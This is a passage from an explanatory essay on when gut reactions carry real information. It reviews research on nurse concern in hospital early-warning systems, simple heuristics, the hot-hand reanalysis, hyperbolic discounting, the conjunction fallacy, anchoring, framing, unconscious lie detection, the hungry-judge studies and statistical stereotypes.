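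In the units with CONCERN, 181 patients died, compared with 265 in the others. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). NEJM Journal Watch reports mortality of 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The average stay was also shorter, 6.6 days instead of 7.2. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25% more likely, which fits the idea that staff acted on the warnings in time.

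The extra transfers could also have lowered the count of deaths without saving anyone. The analysis followed patients only to their first serious event, so someone who went unexpectedly to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer. In the raw figures, the extra transfers were about 0.18% of patients and the gap in deaths was 0.40%, so this effect could probably explain less than half of the gap. The combined rate of death, cardiac arrest, sepsis and unplanned transfer was also lower with CONCERN, at 6.9% compared with 8.4%, and moving patients between these categories cannot explain that.

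The trial is good evidence that introducing CONCERN improved care, but it doesn't isolate the value of nurses' hunches. Only the units with CONCERN received a score on the login screen, an explanation of each prediction, and staff training. A vital-sign score with the same display and training might have saved some of the same patients. To isolate the value of the hunches, researchers would have to compare two systems that differed only in the data used to calculate the score.

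The nurses also already knew they were concerned. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti credits the system with making nurses' instincts visible to the whole care team. If that is how it works, part of the benefit comes from better communication, and a hospital might get some of that benefit by making it easier for nurses to speak up.

### Combining concern with vital signs

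In *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much the nurses' data adds to predictions. They used records of 63,285 intensive-care admissions at American hospitals, in which 5.4% of patients died or had a cardiac arrest. They compared 12-hour-ahead predictions based on a standard vital-sign score, on how often nurses recorded observations, and on both.

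The main measure, the F-measure, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of deteriorating patients who set off an alarm. A perfect system would score 1. The F-measure was 0.16 for the vital-sign score, 0.19 for the nurses' data and 0.25 for the two combined. About 12% of alarms were correct with the vital-sign score alone, compared with 26% for the combination, which also detected slightly more of the deteriorating patients.

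Some of this gain may come from better weighting of the vital signs rather than from the nurses' data. The vital-sign score triggered an alarm whenever it passed a fixed threshold, while the combined model learned from past patients how much weight to give each vital sign. The nurses' data had learned weights both alone and in the combination, so the study shows more clearly that vital signs add to the nurses' data than that the nurses' data adds to vital signs.

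The vital-sign score was also simple. Wan and colleagues note that they did not compare the nurses' data with more elaborate intensive-care scores, and that the results may not apply to ordinary wards. Nurses may also check a patient often because a doctor ordered it or because everyone already recognises that the illness is severe. A fairer test would train the same learning method on everything in the chart, with and without the nurses' patterns, and compare its predictions for new patients.

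### When there is no outcome to check

All these methods need an outcome that someone can observe later, such as a death, a return to hospital or a student's enrolment the following year. Usually, no such outcome shows what a person wants. Suppose a woman turns down a well-paid job because it feels wrong. If the company collapses a year later, that is evidence about any hunch she had that it was in trouble, but it doesn't show whether she would have wanted the job if the company had been sound.

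Her later choices cannot supply the missing outcome, because they may contain the same mixture of preferences and mistakes as the first one. Asking her a year later whether she is satisfied does not supply it either, since her answer is another reaction and may depend on how her week has gone. A researcher could record every cue she saw and every choice she made and still lack the outcome needed to calculate C.

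## Which apparent biases turn out to fit the real world?

When no outcome shows whether a reaction was right, researchers can still compare it with a formal standard, such as a law of probability, and call any systematic departure a bias. But the standard may not suit the situation, or the researchers may have misapplied it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have argued since the 1990s that some supposed biases come from simple rules that work well where people use them. They call this fit between a rule and its environment ecological rationality. In *Environments That Make Us Smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer attribute the rules' accuracy to how information is structured in those environments.

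### Two rules that leave out most of the evidence

A person can use the recognition heuristic to judge which of two things scores higher on some measure. If they recognise only one, they choose that one. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, give the example of a visitor to Wimbledon in 2003 who has heard of Andy Roddick but not Tommy Robredo, and so bets on Roddick, who did win. In the men's matches of 2003 and 2005, name recognition predicted the winners at least as accurately as the official rankings and the seedings.

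Knowing more can lower a person's score on a quiz. Suppose the quiz asks which of two cities is larger, for all 45 pairs among ten cities. When a person recognises only one city in a pair, that city is the larger one 80% of the time. When they recognise both, they use other facts they know and are right 60% of the time. A person who recognises all ten cities therefore gets 60% right. A person who recognises five can use recognition on 25 pairs, use facts on 10 and guess on 10, for an expected 20 + 6 + 5 = 31 correct answers, or 69%. This happens only when recognition is a better guide than the person's other knowledge.

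Take-the-best is a rule for people who know something about both options. It has three steps:

1. Go through the cues in order of validity, which is the share of correct answers a cue gives when the two options differ on it.
2. Stop at the first cue on which they differ.
3. Choose the option which that cue favours.

Someone comparing two cities might first ask whether either is the national capital. If neither is, they might ask whether either has a team in the top football league. If only one does, they choose that city and ignore everything else they know.

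Gigerenzer and his colleagues compared take-the-best with multiple regression, which fits the best weighted sum of all the cues, on 20 prediction problems, including city populations and dropout rates at Chicago high schools. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average and regression used 7.7, yet take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately. Regression did better only on the cases used to fit it. Experienced decision theorists whom the researchers asked to guess the result typically expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

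An even simpler rule, called 1/N, did well in a test on investments. It divides money equally among the N available funds and uses no past prices. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a study that compared it, on seven investment problems, with 14 mathematical models that used ten years of past prices. Among the 15 methods, 1/N came first on one measure of risk-adjusted return, fifth on another, and second on how little trading it required. None of the models consistently earned more than 1/N.

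### Why a crude rule can beat a flexible one

Imagine that many people use the same method to predict something, but each has learned from a different sample of past cases. Their expected squared error has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

Bias is the gap between a method's average prediction and the true average outcome. Variance measures how widely the method's predictions scatter around their average. Irreducible error is chance variation in the outcome, which no method can predict. These three parts of the error can be added together because the scatter in the predictions is unrelated to the chance variation in the outcome.

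Suppose the true average temperature on some date is 20°C, and people estimate it from a few past readings. With a flexible method, half of them predict 17°C and half predict 23°C. Their average is right, so the bias is 0, but every prediction is 3 degrees from that average, so the variance is 9. With a crude rule, half predict 21°C and half predict 23°C. Their average is 2 degrees too high, so the squared bias is 4, but the variance is only 1. Leaving out the irreducible error, which is the same for both, the mean squared error is 0 + 9 = 9 for the flexible method and 4 + 1 = 5 for the crude rule, so the crude rule is more accurate overall even though it is wrong on average.

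Enough extra data would reverse the result, because variance shrinks as readings accumulate and this kind of bias does not. If both variances fell in proportion to the amount of data, the two methods would have the same error, 4.5, with twice as many readings. With four times as many, the flexible method would have the lower error, 2.25 compared with 4.25.

Gigerenzer and Brighton think take-the-best succeeds because it ignores how the cues overlap. Its rivals try to estimate this overlap, and small samples make those estimates unreliable. When Gigerenzer and Brighton changed take-the-best to account for this overlap when ordering its cues, it lost its advantage over more complex methods. So someone with little experience may do better to react to one good cue than to weigh everything they have noticed.

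### Do people follow these rules?

A rule can predict well on a computer even if people don't use it. Under the strongest version of the recognition heuristic, people who recognise only one option ignore anything else they know about it. Richter and Späth tested this in 2006 by teaching German participants which familiar American cities had international airports and telling them that an airport is a strong sign of a large population. Participants then compared each familiar city with an unfamiliar one. They chose the familiar city 82% of the time when they knew it had no airport, compared with 95% and 98% in the other conditions. Richter and Späth concluded that people combine recognition with other knowledge.

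Gigerenzer and Brighton looked at the same data person by person. Nine participants chose the familiar city in all 32 comparisons in which it had no airport, and eight more did so in 31. These 17 were a majority, and a minority who answered differently had pulled the average down. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2011) add that the recognition heuristic still predicted people's answers best when Gigerenzer and four colleagues specified five rival rules that let further knowledge outweigh recognition.

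The minority's answers show that not everyone follows the rule. The majority's answers are harder to interpret, because a person who ignores the missing airport makes the same choices as one who considers it but finds recognition more convincing. This difference hardly matters for predicting what people will choose, but it matters more for understanding what information a gut reaction contains.

### The hot hand

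Most basketball players and fans believe in the hot hand, the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985 Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky tested this with 26 players at Cornell University. Most took 100 shots each, from a distance at which they were expected to make about half. They made 49% of shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers called the belief a cognitive illusion, and it became a textbook example of irrationality.

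Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a mistake in the comparison. Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times, writes down each flip that comes right after a head, and calculates what share of those flips are heads. The three flips can produce eight equally likely sequences.

| Sequence | Flips written down | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
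| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | ½ |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Averaging the six sequences that have a share gives (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + ½ + 1) / 6 = 5/12, or about 42%, instead of the 50% most people expect. The flips are still independent, and four of the eight recorded flips in the table are heads. The average share is lower because it gives every sequence the same weight, so the two heads in HHH count for no more than the single tail in HTT.

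The 1985 study averaged players' percentages in the same way. A player with no hot hand who makes half of 100 shots should, on average, seem to shoot about eight percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses, but the researchers had expected no difference. *Do Steph Curry and Klay Thompson Have Hot Hands?* (2017) notes the irony that the 1985 researchers misunderstood how short random sequences behave, which is what they thought basketball fans had done.

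When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the mistake, the average difference between a player's two percentages rose from 3 points to 13. Thirteen points is about the gap between the median and the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season. Of the 25 players they could compare, 19 shot better after hits. They got similar results by repeatedly shuffling each player's hits and misses, a method that avoids the problem. Data from 28 years of the NBA's three-point contest also showed a difference, of 8 points after correction.

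Fans were right that the hot hand exists, but that doesn't show they can tell who has it. Miller and Sanjurjo accept that players and coaches may sometimes see a hot hand that isn't there, or react too strongly to a real one. A feeling that a player is "on" carries information only if the player then shoots better than their record and recent shots would predict.

### Taking the money now

Many people would rather have $50 now than $100 in six months, but would also rather have $100 in nine months than $50 in three. *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) traces this finding to the psychologist George Ainslie in the early 1980s. It looks inconsistent, because the extra $50 requires six more months of waiting in both cases. In the standard economic model, exponential discounting, each month of delay removes the same proportion of a reward's value, so a person should choose the same sum both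 times. People's choices fit a hyperbolic curve better. On that curve, a reward delayed by time t keeps 1/(1 + kt) of its value, where a larger k means steeper discounting, and each additional month removes a smaller proportion of the remaining value.

In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Sozou showed that this curve can be a sensible response to risk. Debtors default, and animals that store food may lose it to raiders, as *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* notes. Suppose that a promised reward can fall through at a constant rate λ. The chance that it survives until time t is e^(−λt), so a person who knew λ would discount exponentially. Now suppose the person doesn't know λ and thinks low rates are likelier than high ones, following the exponential distribution (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which has an average of k. The chance of getting the reward is the average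 of e^(−λt) over all possible rates:

∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is the hyperbolic curve. It flattens because a promise that has survived for a long time is probably a safe one.

If k = 0.25 per month, $100 in six months is worth 100/2.5 = $40 today, so it makes sense for the person to take $50 now. But $100 in nine months is worth 100/3.25, or about $31, and $50 in three months is worth 50/1.75, or about $29, so it also makes sense for the person to plan to wait for the $100.

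Sozou's argument does not, however, justify planning to wait and then taking the $50 when the day comes. Suppose three months pass and both offers still stand. That is evidence that the promise is fairly safe. The chance that it survives another six months is 1.75/3.25, or 54%, so the $100 is worth about $54 and the person should still wait.

Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, tested whether people really see delayed rewards as risky in this way. They asked 31 students in Tokyo to choose between imaginary sums of money now and later, and then say how sure they were that the later money would arrive. The students' stated confidence fell along a hyperbolic curve, and those whose confidence fell faster tended to discount more steeply. But students typically gave money due in a year about a 60% chance of arriving,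 while their discount rates imply that they typically valued it at more than 80% of the full amount. Takahashi and colleagues concluded that risk does not fully explain discounting and that people may also dislike waiting.

An experiment with children gives more direct evidence that trust matters. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, gave 28 children aged three to five an art project. A researcher offered each child some worn crayons and promised to bring better art supplies if the child waited. Later, she made a similar promise about stickers. She kept both promises to half the children, but each time came back to the others with nothing and apologised.

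Each child then took the marshmallow test, choosing between eating one marshmallow at once and getting two by waiting for the researcher to return. Children who had seen her keep her promises waited 12 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and 9 of the 14 lasted the full 15 minutes. The others waited an average of 3 minutes and 2 seconds, and only 1 of the 14 lasted the full time. The two groups did not differ systematically in how contented or restless they seemed at the start of the wait, so a bad mood probably does not explain the result.

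Psychologists had often treated waiting time in this test as a measure of self-control. Kidd and colleagues don't deny that self-control matters. But they assigned children to the groups at random, so the nine-minute gap must come mostly from what the children had just seen. An observer, or an AI, that saw only a child eating the marshmallow could easily mistake distrust for impatience.

### Linda the bank teller

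In an experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. When people ranked several statements about her by probability, between 80% and 90% put "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy and thought people had judged how closely Linda resembled each description instead of how probable it was.

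Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, replied that "probable" has nonmathematical meanings in everyday language, such as "plausible" or "credible". People expect speakers to say relevant things. Linda's politics would be irrelevant to a purely mathematical question, so people look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description useful.

In one study, 18 students in Munich answered the Linda question and then explained the word "probability" to an imaginary person who spoke little German. Fifteen committed the conjunction fallacy, and 12 of them gave no mathematical meaning for the word. In a second study, some students first rated how typical Linda was of each group, which gave the description a purpose before the probability question. The share who committed the fallacy fell from 88% to 59%, or from 82% to 27% among students who were thinking aloud.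 In a third study, 20 students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each statement, and none committed the fallacy.

Kahneman and Tversky had a different explanation for why questions about numbers help, summarised in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). They argued that a person who estimates both numbers side by side can see that one group contains the other and correct the first impression. When they put the questions to separate groups of people, the average estimate for "bank tellers and active feminists" was higher than for "bank tellers". Hertwig objected that "and" is ambiguous too, since "We invited friends and colleagues" does not mean that every guest was both.

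Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to settle the matter with joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Separate groups estimated how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, or were both bank tellers and feminists, and the wording of the questions varied. The experiments also varied the number of unrelated categories, such as teachers, that people judged at the same time.

| Average estimate out of 100 | One other category | No other category | Five other categories |
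|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Both, joined by "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Clearer wording removed the conjunction fallacy when people had no other category to judge, as Hertwig had predicted, but not when other categories were present. Kahneman suspected that comparing categories encourages people to judge by resemblance. He and Hertwig still disagreed at the end. The debate over the meaning of "and" has also continued. Tentori and Crupi (2011) rejected a later version of the argument in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*.

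Asking people to bet avoids the word "probable", since a bet pays only if the statement is true. Collins reports in *Debating the conjunction fallacy* that when 60 people were asked which statement about Linda they would rather bet $10 on, 56% still chose the feminist bank teller. Language therefore probably explains some of the original result, but many people do make the mistake. They are right that Linda resembles a feminist bank teller, but wrong to use that resemblance to decide how to bet.

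### A good rule in the wrong place

A rule that works for one question can be useless for another. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that choosing the city whose name is recognised identifies the larger of two Swiss cities 86% of the time, but is about as accurate as a coin toss for judging which is nearer to or farther from Interlaken, in the centre of the country. People seem to sense the difference, since 89% relied on recognition to judge population and 54% to judge distance. Take-the-best can also fail. In one simulated environment with unrelated cues, it had no bias but still predicted less accurately than the version that accounts for overlap between cues, because take-the-best's predictions varied more from sample to sample.

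Almost any bias would be sensible in some easily imagined world. Steep discounting suits someone whose debtors often disappear, but a particular person who takes $50 today over $100 later may not have such debtors. One way to find out is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes, as Kidd and colleagues did. If someone still takes the $50 when a bank they fully trust guarantees the $100, fear of not being paid cannot be the reason.

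Even a habit learned from real experience can outlast the conditions that made it useful. A child whose family often breaks promises may be wise to eat treats at once at home. But if the same child does so when a researcher who keeps her word has promised an extra marshmallow for waiting, the child misses out on it.

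## When are gut reactions simply wrong?

A rule of thumb that misleads people in one setting may serve them well in another. Some gut reactions can't be defended that way, because they change with something irrelevant to the decision or stay the same when something important changes. The person having the reaction would usually agree about what matters to the decision and what doesn't.

### Football scores and wheels of fortune

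An incidental emotion is a feeling caused by something unrelated to the decision at hand. Some of the best evidence that such feelings affect serious decisions comes from Louisiana judges whose sentences varied with football results. Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, studied the sentences that 209 judges gave to 9,234 first-time juvenile offenders between 1996 and 2012. They compared sentences in weeks that followed different results for the Louisiana State University (LSU) team, using betting odds to separate surprises from expected results. The odds predicted scores well, so when a clear favourite lost, the loss was largely luck and unrelated to the cases waiting in court.

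After LSU lost a game it was expected to win, sentences were 32 days longer (95% confidence interval about 6 to 58 days), or 6% of the 514-day average. The effect was gone by the second week. Surprise wins and losses in close games had no clear effect. Surprise results for other prominent college teams made no difference, and neither did LSU games not yet played.

Judges who had been LSU undergraduates added 72 days to sentences after a surprise loss, compared with 11 for other judges, which supports the idea that disappointment was the cause. Black defendants received 43 extra days and white defendants 5, though the evidence for that difference is weaker. The study depends on only 14 surprise losses, after which judges handed down 781 sentences. Still, these judges had time to deliberate, and deliberation apparently did not remove the effect of their disappointment.

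An irrelevant number can have a similar influence without any emotion, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the exact percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

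Legal training does not prevent anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimates toward it. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), German legal professionals read about a shoplifter and rolled a pair of loaded dice. Those who rolled a 3 recommended sentences of about five months on average, and those who rolled a 9 about eight. People can reasonably expect a number mentioned in ordinary conversation to be relevant, but not one they have just rolled on dice.

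### Lives saved and lives lost

Wording can change a choice even when the options stay the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. Only 22% chose the certain option, although saving 200 of the 600 means that 400 die.

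Richard Klein and colleagues replicated the result with 36 groups of participants in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), though the effect was about half as large as in the original experiment.

One objection is that the wording is ambiguous, as in the dispute about Linda the bank teller. "200 people will be saved" doesn't specify what happens to the other 400, so a reader may take it to mean that at least 200 will live. The two certain options then differ, and it is sensible to prefer the first. David Mandel (2014) found in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* that the effect disappeared when the wording was "exactly 200". But Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016), in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, made the missing information clear and still found an effect. Ambiguity may therefore explain part of the original result, but probably not all of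 it.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

People can also fail to react to a difference that matters. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, asked people how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds were drowning. They told one group that this would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The first group offered 4 cents a bird, about 90 times as much as the third.

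Kahneman's explanation was that people picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and put a price on how the picture makes them feel. The picture is much the same for any number of birds.

However, the survey had a weakness, because it also told people what share of the bird population they would save (much less than 1%, less than 1%, or about 2%). Someone who cares about the survival of the species might reasonably see little difference between these. Few households have $8,000 to spare for birds, so we shouldn't expect payments to rise a hundredfold either. And a person who gives to do their bit may not mind how many birds it saves. But if someone cares about each bird's suffering, it is hard to justify offering $80 to save some birds and only $88 to save a hundred times as many.

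### Trustworthy faces

People judge a stranger's trustworthiness almost as soon as they see his or her face, and they tend to agree with each other, but their agreement is poor evidence that they are right. Rule et al. (2013) found no relationship between how trustworthy students looked to others and whether the students had cheated.

The meta-analysis *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (2021) found a correlation of .14, across faces, between looking trustworthy and being trustworthy. If both qualities follow a bell curve, someone who always picked the more trustworthy-looking of two strangers would be right about 54% of the time. A second analysis, of how well individual judges did, found a correlation of .27, with better results for aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than for honesty or criminality. The meta-analysis concluded that accuracy this modest is unlikely to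 be useful in practice.

Earlier studies may have overestimated how well people can judge trustworthiness from faces. Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, point out that many of these studies reused one set of photographs, and that some deliberately chose the faces that people had judged most accurately before. In their own experiment, which used real money, 131 students in Zurich each saw photographs of 31 people and decided whether to send each of them 10 Swiss francs. The experimenters tripled any money sent, and the person in the photograph had already decided how much of the 30 francs to return.

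The students were no more likely to send money to people who returned more of it. In a second experiment, 266 students tried to predict how trustworthy people were, and their predictions were unrelated to the truth. The first experiment used only 31 faces, so it could easily have missed a correlation as small as .14. It is better evidence against a correlation large enough to justify how sure a face can make us feel about whom to trust.

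Jaeger and colleagues also mention a reason to expect that people can't judge honesty very accurately from faces. If a facial feature reliably indicated honesty, dishonest people who had it would benefit from being trusted, and the feature would become less reliable.

### Detecting lies without knowing it

Ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney (2014) claimed in *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection* that people may sense dishonesty but lose the information when they try to judge it consciously. Newspapers told readers to trust their instincts about liars.

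Ten Brinke and her colleagues showed participants videos of two suspects, one lying and one telling the truth. When asked directly which was which, participants were right 49.6% of the time, no better than chance. They then sorted words such as "honest" and "deceitful" into categories while a photograph of one suspect flashed too briefly for them to notice. They sorted words slightly faster when the photograph matched the word, for example when the liar's face came before "deceitful". The difference was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that people detect lies more accurately without conscious thought.

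Franz and von Luxburg (2014), in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy in the Neurosciences*, reanalysed the data to see how often one could tell from a participant's response time alone whether the face and the word had matched. The best method in theory, which treats fast responses as matches and slow ones as mismatches, was right 50.6% of the time, and a method that learned its cut-off from part of the data was right 49.3%. Even the cut-off that worked best in hindsight for each participant gave less than 54%.

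The difference between the averages was real but tiny. Matching faces made people 4.4 milliseconds faster, while a person's response times typically varied by 146.5 milliseconds from one trial to the next. Dividing the first figure by the second gives d = 0.03. For two bell curves of equal width whose averages lie d standard deviations apart, the best possible accuracy on a single case is

accuracy = Φ(d / 2),

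where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its average. Here Φ(0.015) is 50.6%, which agrees with the reanalysis.

Statistical significance depends instead on the difference divided by the uncertainty in the average. With 66 participants and many trials each, that uncertainty was 2.0 milliseconds. The difference was 2.2 times the uncertainty, just enough to be significant. Four times as many participants would halve the uncertainty and make the result look far more convincing, but the accuracy on a single case would still be 50.6%.

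| | Lie-detection experiment | With four times as many participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 4.4 ms | 4.4 ms |
| Uncertainty in the average | 2.0 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Difference divided by uncertainty | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Best accuracy on one response | 50.6% | 50.6% |

Averaging many responses to the same suspect could in principle improve accuracy, but an observer would need about 2,000 independent responses to reach 75%, and the effect would have to last that long. The Association for Psychological Science's *Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection* reports that Franz and von Luxburg tried various ways of combining the trials they had, and none classified the suspects well. It adds that ten Brinke and her colleagues declined to write a rebuttal.

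The same mistake may affect other famous findings. *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (2020) calls this way of comparing direct and indirect tasks standard in its field and uses the lie-detection study as a typical example. Franz and von Luxburg used the published graph from a well-known 1998 experiment on hidden numbers to estimate the accuracy of its response times. They got about 55%, while participants who judged the numbers directly had scored 53% and 54%. They do not deny that unconscious processing exists.

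This reasoning also limits what we can conclude from the football study. The effect of 32 days is only about a tenth of the standard deviation of sentence lengths. It matters to the defendants as a group, but nobody could tell from a single sentence whether LSU had just lost.

### Are judges harsher before lunch?

Researchers who look for bias can also make mistakes. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. Prisoners won about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end. After the judge's food break, the rate returned to about 65%. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier decision of leaving the prisoner where he is.

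The drop is suspiciously large. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% equals almost two standard deviations. By comparison, when 23 laboratories jointly tested whether mental effort weakens later self-control, they found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

The conclusion also depends on late cases resembling early ones. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people who worked with the parole boards and learned that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In their own data, these prisoners won 15% of the time and prisoners with lawyers won 35%. That difference could lower the success rate by at most 20 percentage points, so it cannot explain the whole pattern. But Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, notes that a lawyer with several clients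 might also present the strongest case first. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for lawyers, but did not report how much smaller it became.

Glöckner showed that a judge with no bias at all could produce a similar curve. Rulings in a prisoner's favour took 7.4 minutes on average and refusals took 5.2. Suppose that a judge avoids starting a case that looks too long to finish before the break. In Glöckner's simulation, when five minutes remain, only 12% of the favourable cases are short enough to start, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all cases are favourable, the share among those she can still start is

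(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 13%.

The long cases she postpones then raise the success rate at the start of the next session. This explanation requires the judge to roughly estimate the length of the next case, perhaps from the thickness of the file, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about the next case. When the simulated judge had no foresight, the decline was only about 15%, and it appeared only because Glöckner copied the original study's practice of dropping the last 5% of cases in each session.

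Two of the original researchers returned to the question in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025). They and their colleagues analysed a new set of 804 rulings from the same setting and kept the cases at the end of each session. The success rate fell from about 60% to about 30%. Having a lawyer did not explain the decline, and they found little sign that judges aimed for a certain session length. They report that, according to officials, the prison service set the order of cases at random. The 2011 paper said the order depended on when lawyers arrived, but only about 40% of the prisoners in the new data had a lawyer.

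The new study also found that prisoners whose cases came later were more likely to return to prison. Meier and colleagues conclude that longer imprisonment makes people reoffend. The same pattern would appear if riskier prisoners tended to come last for some unrecorded reason, and the late refusals would then partly reflect good judgement. But the recorded features of early and late cases were similar, and Meier and colleagues calculate that hidden differences would have to be much larger than the recorded ones to explain the result.

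A smaller decline is therefore plausible, but its cause is unknown, and hunger is only one possible explanation. Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023), in *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India*, studied about half a million cases and found that Muslim judges acquitted more defendants when the fast was more demanding. Higher courts also overturned fewer of their decisions. Religious fasting differs from ordinary hunger between meals, but the result shows that hunger does not always make judges harsh.

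Chatziathanasiou objects to the way writers on law and technology use the original finding about hungry judges. They often cite it to argue that human judgement is so arbitrary that an algorithm could hardly be worse. The football study is better evidence of arbitrary sentencing, and it suggests a difference of 6%.

### When a stereotype is statistically accurate

All these reactions are mistakes by the person's own standards because they track the wrong thing or nothing at all. Stereotypes can be a harder case, because some reflect a real statistical pattern that the person doesn't want to act on.

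The philosopher Tamar Gendler (2011) discusses an example in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias*. In 1995 the black historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at his club in Washington to celebrate the Presidential Medal of Freedom he was to receive the next day. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Few of the club's members were black, but many of its attendants were.

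Gendler argues that people who reject racism but live in a society divided by race face a dilemma. If they ignore how race is related to things like jobs and income, they give up true information. If they take it in, she thinks, it will trigger associations that they reject, and the mental effort of keeping those in check will make it harder to think clearly.

Katherine Puddifoot argued in *Dissolving the Epistemic/Ethical Dilemma over Implicit Bias* (2017) that resisting stereotypes often doesn't make people's judgments less accurate. It may make them more accurate, because stereotypes lead people to overlook details about the individual and misread ambiguous behaviour. Alex Madva argued in *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias* (2016) that people can know a statistic without having it come to mind whenever they meet someone. They can train themselves to recall it only when it is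 useful, such as when studying discrimination.

Franklin's evening supports Puddifoot. Suppose that 25 black people were at the club, 20 of them attendants and 5 members or guests. A black person there would have an 80% chance of being an attendant. But all the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not, so for anyone who looked at his clothes, the chance was zero and his race added no information.

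Sometimes there is no uniform to look at and the reaction does improve the prediction, but it still may not be worth following. If a correct guess saves the woman trouble b and a wrong one does harm h, acting on an 80% chance of being right is worthwhile only if 0.8 × b > 0.2 × h, which means the harm must be less than four times the trouble saved. Here the insult to Franklin was considerable, and a correct guess would have saved the woman only a moment's trouble.

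The errors also fall on the same people. If every guest followed the rule, the five black members and guests would receive all the mistaken requests, every evening. In *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations*, Renée Bolinger (2020) argues that because these harms accumulate, a person may believe the odds and still be wrong to act as though the guess were true.

Acting on a stereotype can also help keep it accurate. An employer who rejects applicants from a group because its members tend to lack experience denies them a chance to gain it. The prediction then comes true partly because of the employer, much as the physician with unwashed hands gave his patients the typhoid he had predicted.

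Finally, a person may reject the reaction whatever the consequences, because they think it unfair to treat someone according to race. More accurate statistics would not change that person's mind, because the decision to follow a reaction depends on the person's values as well as on what the reaction predicts.

### Two marks of a mistaken reaction

In each of these failures, the reaction either changes with something the person agrees is irrelevant or fails to change with something the person agrees matters. The first kind includes the effects of football results, dice and the disgusting picture in the card game. It also includes the effect of the stereotype, if the woman agrees that race should not decide whom she asks for her coat. The second kind includes the bird survey and the students in Zurich, who wanted to find people who would return their money but were just as ready to trust people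 who would not.

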